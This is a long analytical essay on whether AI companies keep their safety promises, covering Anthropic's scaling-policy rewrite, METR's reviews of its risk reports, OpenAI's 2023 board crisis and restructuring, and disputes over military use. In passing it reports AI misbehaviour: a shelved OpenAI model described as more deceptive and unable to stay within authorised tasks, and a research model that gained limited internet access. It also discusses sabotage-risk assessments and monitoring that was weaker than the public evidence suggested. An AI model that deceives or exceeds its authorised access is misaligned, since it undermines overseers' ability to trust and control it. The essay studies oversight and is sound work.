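Karnofsky also raised a more unusual objection, that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Staff expected the next thresholds to require security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done the company enormous damage. He felt great pressure to find that models had not crossed one, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

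Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen without anybody lying. Let *H* be what the company would lose by wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe, *C* the cost of a pause, and *q* the chance, in the staff's view, that the model is dangerous. A company that only weighs costs will declare the threshold crossed when

*q* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose *H* is 100. If the company would lose 10 by pausing, a 10% chance of danger is enough for it to stop. If the pause would last for years and the loss would be 60, the company will stop only when the chance is above 60%. The model and the test results could be the same in both cases. When the results are ambiguous, staff can also settle on a lower *q* in good faith.

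Anthropic's decisions in February 2026 fit this account closely. On 10 February it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

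The timing was probably not as bad as it looks. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed. When Anthropic launched the previous model, it also promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by later models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it did so for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial version, had found the risk very low but not negligible.

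Williams and Freund accept that the old rules created a perverse incentive. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. The second would have rewarded the company for arguing that it was adding little to the total risk, even when this was untrue. They prefer the third option.

Anthropic could also have kept the penalty and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed the line. The judgement is distorted because the people who make it work for the company that would bear the penalty. Karnofsky objects that hardly any outside organization has both the expertise and the independence to judge, and that a company has little defence against an unreasonable verdict based on secret information. These difficulties are serious, but they do not justify leaving the judgement with the company, and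 Anthropic has since begun to bring outsiders in.

### Amended or broken

Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes following a rule from promising not to change it, and the distinction fits this case closely. Anthropic never promised not to change the RSP. It called the policy a living document from the start, and it announced the new version publicly. The board probably followed the existing procedure when it approved the rewrite, since version 3.0 requires board approval for any change and Anthropic describes that version's governance rules as similar to the earlier ones. In the narrow sense, Anthropic amended the policy lawfully.

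Many people had understood the promise differently. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. Those conversations were private, but Mowshowitz also reprints an exchange from the policy's early days. A critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

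That reading of the exchange is defensible, and another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, calls the exchange a poor example. But he concedes that much of the text of version 1.0, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He thinks this showed "pretty poor judgement" and counts himself among those at fault. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression, though he says he never saw the policy that way himself. These admissions are the best evidence on the question because both men had reasons not to make them.

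It matters whether anyone relied on the promise. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some part in recruitment but disputed the claim about regulation, saying the company had hoped successful voluntary rules would become law. Williams and Freund count California's SB 53 among the laws that built on such rules.

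The long preparation also counts against Anthropic. Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. For about a year, people inside the company were debating whether to drop the pause while the published policy still contained the promise. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release, but a person deciding in 2025 whether to take a job at Anthropic would probably have wanted to know that it was under discussion.

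Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He still thinks it was better for Anthropic to admit this early than to wait until the promise required a pause. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but he thinks people should hold Anthropic accountable for having made the promise. In a follow-up, the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes trust as the central principle of the new version, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

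The new policy's supporters answer that this undervalues openness. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote that the new commitments still have "some heft", because outsiders can check more of what the company does. Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively but came to a cautiously favourable view for similar reasons. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought less had been lost than others believed. They remain concerned that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic will be judging its own performance.

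Mowshowitz is right about the promise, though Williams and Freund may still be right about the policy. Anthropic encouraged people to treat a revisable plan as a binding commitment, accepted the resulting trust, and then revised the plan. This did not breach the policy's terms, but it could still disappoint people who had relied on the promise. Public anger was almost the only penalty available, and it came after the decision.

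### Who could have stopped the change

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. The officer is an employee who also oversees how the company carries out the policy and decides how to interpret it. If the same procedure applied in February 2026, the board could have blocked the rewrite.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had a weaker position. Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose some of its directors. The board has to consult the Trust on changes to the RSP but does not need its agreement. The Trust could still object, or try to influence the board through the directors it had chosen.

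Version 3.0 did give the Trust a veto over the Risk Report, which both it and the board must approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. This is a check on the argument that the old escape clause had allowed. In April 2026, version 3.2 added regular briefings for the Trust and let it demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. But Anthropic still only has to consult the Trust when it rewrites the policy, so the board could remove all these powers without the Trust's consent.

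The Trust may also be less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 share filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it would take control of the company only after enough founders had left. He thinks its members seem suited to corporate governance but not to judging AI safety.

Anthropic's employees are probably the strongest enforcers, because the company cannot build models without them. Like the captains in Myerson's strong court, they would need to know what had gone wrong in order to act together. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. It narrowed this in July to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest, because some information was very sensitive and the company was growing. Two hundred people is still a large group, and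 the policy protects employees from retaliation if they report violations.

### METR's reviews

METR, an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed.

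Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. Its assessment of misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on four claims (*Risk Report*, 2026): the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also highlighted a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, which are part of the ASL-3 protections, the firmest promise left in the policy.

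In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Material Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

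The terms of this review were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for its restraint, but readers would not normally learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

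The terms then improved. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026) reported that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their analysis. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

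Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that such arrangements could not restrain the company. Gyges's reasons were that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic weaken the charge that it is too close to be candid. The objection about Anthropic's power to withdraw authority is harder to answer. The policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the research threshold and omits material a reader would need. Even then, the reviewers can only publish their findings, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead.

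## OpenAI's founding promises and the board's power over its chief executive

METR can criticize Anthropic but cannot dismiss anyone there. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a stronger check on paper. A non-profit's board controlled the business and could fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said publicly in 2023 that this power was important. The board fired him that November, but he had his job back within five days.

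### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research group. In 2018 it published a Charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must.

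The Charter also makes the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This might happen, for example, once the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that shares its values and is close to building AGI first. Few companies make such a promise. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met these conditions, and the Charter leaves the details to later agreements. So far OpenAI has not stopped competing with anyone, and if it wanted to continue, it could probably find some fault with the rival's values.

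Humanity cannot sue for breach of the Charter, so whether OpenAI kept to it depended on the people in charge. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The non-profit's board controlled this arm, and most of the directors were independent and held no shares in it.

Altman cited this arrangement when he warned about the dangers of AI. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. He added that the board should eventually be "democratised to include all of humanity", according to Analytics India Magazine. That month he also ruled out selling shares to the public any time soon. He expected to make decisions about superintelligence that stock-market investors "would view very strangely", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023).

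These remarks come closer to a personal pledge than anything in the Charter, because Altman was asking people to trust him on the grounds that others could remove him. OpenAI's bylaws did allow a majority of the directors to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Until his own death, Hindenburg had held a similar power over Hitler.

### Five days in November 2023

After three directors left earlier in 2023, the board had six members. On Friday 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman and removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples.

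The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They expected Brockman to stay and report to her, but he resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed him.

By Saturday, investors were working to bring Altman back. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The directors turned him down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive.

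Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, now offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them in a new research unit.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to the board to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other counts differ by a few names. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman three days earlier, publicly apologized and signed too. Some investors were considering legal action against the board.

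On Tuesday 21 November the directors gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Microsoft gained a seat as a non-voting observer.

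A week later Altman thanked Microsoft for being "ready to welcome all of us" and told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee (Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). He rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The power to fire a chief executive works as a penalty if the executive loses something by leaving and the organization can carry on afterwards. Microsoft's offer undermined both requirements. Altman could have continued similar work with many of the same people and Microsoft's money, while the board would have kept control of a company with almost no staff. In the enforcement condition, the offer reduced both *L*, Altman's loss, and *p*, the chance that the board would stand firm.

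Microsoft was protecting its investment, which it could do without a vote on OpenAI's board. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft's lawyers had set up the new subsidiary within 24 hours and that the company put the cost of hiring Altman's team at nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Courthouse News reported that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google.

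The employees had money at stake too. Jones (2023) wrote in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* that Altman's removal put at risk a planned deal for insiders to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The independent directors owned no shares, which was supposed to keep their judgement clear, but it also meant they were asking employees to accept a financial loss they would not bear themselves.

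Employees had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Many liked Altman, and many seem to have thought the directors incompetent. Toner later said that others had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The number of signatures doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Signing was also fairly low-risk, because the signatories said only that they "may choose to resign" and Microsoft had promised them all jobs. The directors were reportedly willing on Monday to find out how many would really leave, but they settled the next day.

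The staff behaved much like the captains in Myerson's strong court. They all knew what had happened, could see one another's signatures, and acted together within a day, which German officers never managed to do against Hitler. But OpenAI's employees were protecting their leader from the board that was supposed to restrain him. Employees' collective power makes them the people most likely to enforce a company's promises, and it can also make the chief executive very hard to remove.

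According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the staff's letter accused the directors of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The Charter gives that statement some support, reckless as it sounds. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve safe AGI. The directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to the company, and the interests of the two could sometimes conflict. But the directors could not act on that duty for long if nearly all the staff disagreed.

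Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity, responded to Altman's old remark about the board by saying, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (quoted in Guest and Meaker (2023), *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). When an interviewer reminded Altman of the remark in January 2024, he replied, "The board did that" (Fortune (2024)). The directors did have the legal power to fire him and used it, but Ord was right about the result.

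### Did the directors bring it on themselves?

Many people blame the directors' conduct more than the design of the company. Nadella testified that OpenAI was "amateur city" that weekend and that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. On this view, the staff might have accepted the decision if the directors had explained it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning important partners, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. The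 firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The criticisms of the process are convincing, but the last finding is less conclusive than it appears, because a board can have good reason to fire a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not oblige it to. The committee that commissioned the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and OpenAI published only the summary of the review.

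More of the old board's reasons came out in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the directors a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (RTÉ). McCauley testified that she had "buckets of concerns", including dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

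So the directors had reasons, but they kept most of them private when they most needed support. A board cannot oversee a company if its chief executive misleads it, and evidence that Altman had done so might have persuaded some of the 747 employees. It probably would not have persuaded enough of them, because the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive. A better-prepared board might have won. But if a safeguard works only when a few part-time directors outmanoeuvre a popular chief executive and the company's largest investor, it is weaker than Altman suggested.

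The episode is a less direct test of safety oversight than people often assume. WilmerHale found that worries about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Employees who would not give up Altman over a dispute about candour might still support a board trying to stop an obviously dangerous model, but nobody has tested that.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, studied how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

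The words "so far" made the promise much smaller than many people assumed. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, for example, 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total. The promise also left unclear how much the team should receive each year.

Even on a modest reading of the promise, OpenAI seems to have broken it. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it.

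Later in 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a team member who then left the company, testified at the Musk trial that it would be hard to achieve the mission "without that kind of work being done". She had also worried that the directors who joined after November 2023 had less safety experience than the people they replaced.

Outsiders could read the 20% pledge, but only OpenAI knew how it was using its computers. The public therefore depended on current or former employees to report a breach.

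### Agreements not to criticize

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

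Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that contained the relevant powers. He may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many long documents. But the clause was a serious threat whether or not OpenAI ever carried it out. The company apologized, removed it, and released most former employees from their promises.

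The exit agreements could have left OpenAI's staff as uninformed about broken promises as the captains of Myerson's absolute ruler. A researcher who resigned because the company had broken a safety promise would have had to give up a fortune to tell the remaining staff.

### The restructuring of 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to raise far more money, and it proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees and outside experts appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to benefit humanity rather than anyone's "private gain". Removing the non-profit's control, they said, would threaten this purpose and make it harder for the attorneys general to protect the public, the charity's beneficiaries. According to Goldman's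 report in *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the non-profit would grow richer as the business succeeded.

An attorney general can sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, but members of the public generally cannot. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. It completed a revised restructuring that October.

| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
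|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares without a cap |
| The non-profit's financial claim | What remained after investors had reached their caps | A stake of about 26% at first, with a right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years |
| Control of the business | The non-profit's board governed it | The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
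| Role of the attorneys general | Supervision of the charity | Supervision of the charity, plus specific written terms |

Microsoft received about 27% of the company, a stake that People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* values at roughly $135 billion. Employees and other investors hold most of the rest. The Foundation's share has since fallen to about 22.5%, but this does not reduce its control, because special voting rights let it appoint directors.

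Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the conditions on which she would not object to OpenAI's restructuring, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with the company. Under these terms, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

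OpenAI made specific promises to two officials who can go to court, and it cannot quietly rewrite those promises. This is a considerable improvement on the Charter. The role of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in the company's safety policy has no comparable outside protection.

Largely the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards, which is the weakness of this arrangement. Delaware asked only that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors not also sit on the company's board. The terms also don't address the problem of November 2023. If the Foundation's directors removed Altman today, they would again depend on employees and investors to accept it.

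The Foundation also had little staff or activity of its own. Nadella acknowledged in court that he did not know of any full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced (GeekWire). He runs a different company, so there may have been some he did not know about. But a controlling body without a staff has to rely heavily on what the company tells it, and McCauley had testified that this reliance was where the old board's oversight broke down.

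OpenAI meanwhile remained free to rewrite its public statements of purpose. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the non-profit had cut almost all of its mission statement in 2024, including any mention of safety. The statement now says only that AGI should benefit all of humanity. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles. The Charter repeatedly used phrases like "we will" and "we commit", but the new principles contained more suggestions for the whole industry and fewer promises by OpenAI, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Anthropic had made a similar move two months earlier. OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in August.

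### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charitable mission he had paid for and enriched insiders. By the time of the trial, he was asking the court to award any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from the board. OpenAI answered that Musk, who owned another AI business, was trying to harm a competitor.

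At the trial in the spring of 2026, Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on non-profits. He testified that in the 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in the 2025 restructuring, the non-profit had given up a great deal without properly valuing what it received. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts. When OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the non-profit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

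The purpose of OpenAI's non-profit was to steer the development of AGI. It had become extremely rich, as OpenAI's lawyer said, but money is only a partial substitute for the power to stop the company.

The jury did not decide these questions because it found on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

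The trial therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, but it shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce such promises. A donor may have little evidence of a breach at first and may miss the deadline to sue while waiting for clear evidence. Musk's commercial interest made him a poor representative of humanity, but few people without such an interest could have paid for the case.

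### Pauses, a shelved model and three dismissals

OpenAI slowed itself down several times in the second half of 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

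When OpenAI resumed, it had changed how it worked. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must pass one review before staff can use them and another before release.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

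These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes make sacrifices for safety when nobody forces it to. Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, and the company could probably have released it legally. The decisions also weaken the claim that competition prevents any single company from pausing.

But OpenAI gave up little. The September pause lasted eleven days, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI chose when to stop, what counted as a sufficient fix and when to start again. If a problem took two years to fix while rivals went ahead, OpenAI would gain far more by continuing, and the decision would still be its own. Its behaviour in the autumn is weak evidence of what it would do then.

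Such a choice also depends on people inside the company willing to report bad news. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

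According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers fear that how the company communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

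Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has good reason to protect sensitive information, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. But even if the dismissals were justified, a colleague who finds a problem now has to guess how much they can safely tell an outside evaluator, and may decide to say nothing.

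## Promises about military use at Google and Anthropic

Employees can sometimes force their company to make a promise. In 2018 Google's staff protested against a military contract, and the company publicly ruled out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance. It withdrew that promise in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop similar limits on military use of its models, and the US government punished it for refusing.

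### Project Maven and Google's list

Google developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon project. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Digital Trends reported more than 4,000 signatures. Google then said it would not renew the contract. About a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI principles (SpaceWar, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018).

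Google's principles listed applications it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" but also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

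Much of the list would have been hard to apply. Software that picks out objects in drone footage can help soldiers find targets, but Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort images, so the list may not have ruled out Project Maven. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* also pointed out that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

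Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the change from screenshots of the old page in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. When a news agency asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025). In the post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", described a global competition for leadership, and said the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Google replaced the list with promises of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

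Rapid progress is a good reason to revise a policy, but it does not explain why Google dropped the limit on weapons instead of updating it. The argument about democracies is more relevant, but it could justify almost any military work for a democratic government. In a letter to Google published by his office, Senator Markey complained that the blog post's closest acknowledgment of the change was a vague promise to "pursue AI responsibly".

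Five months later, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, according to records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In February 2026, more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to restrict military use of its Gemini models in the way Anthropic was then restricting Claude (Fortune, 2026).

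### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

The best account of Anthropic's dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the uncontested facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. These terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. With these terms in place, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

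In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on another of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

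On 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

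Two days later, Amodei (2026) answered in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic said the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses (Fortune, 2026), and Amodei refused to give way.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

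The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in the signed memo that justified the designation.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

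| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation and both bans on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Struck down the designation on 27 August and blocked both bans | Upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |
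| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

Lin relied heavily on the order of events. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. She also found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

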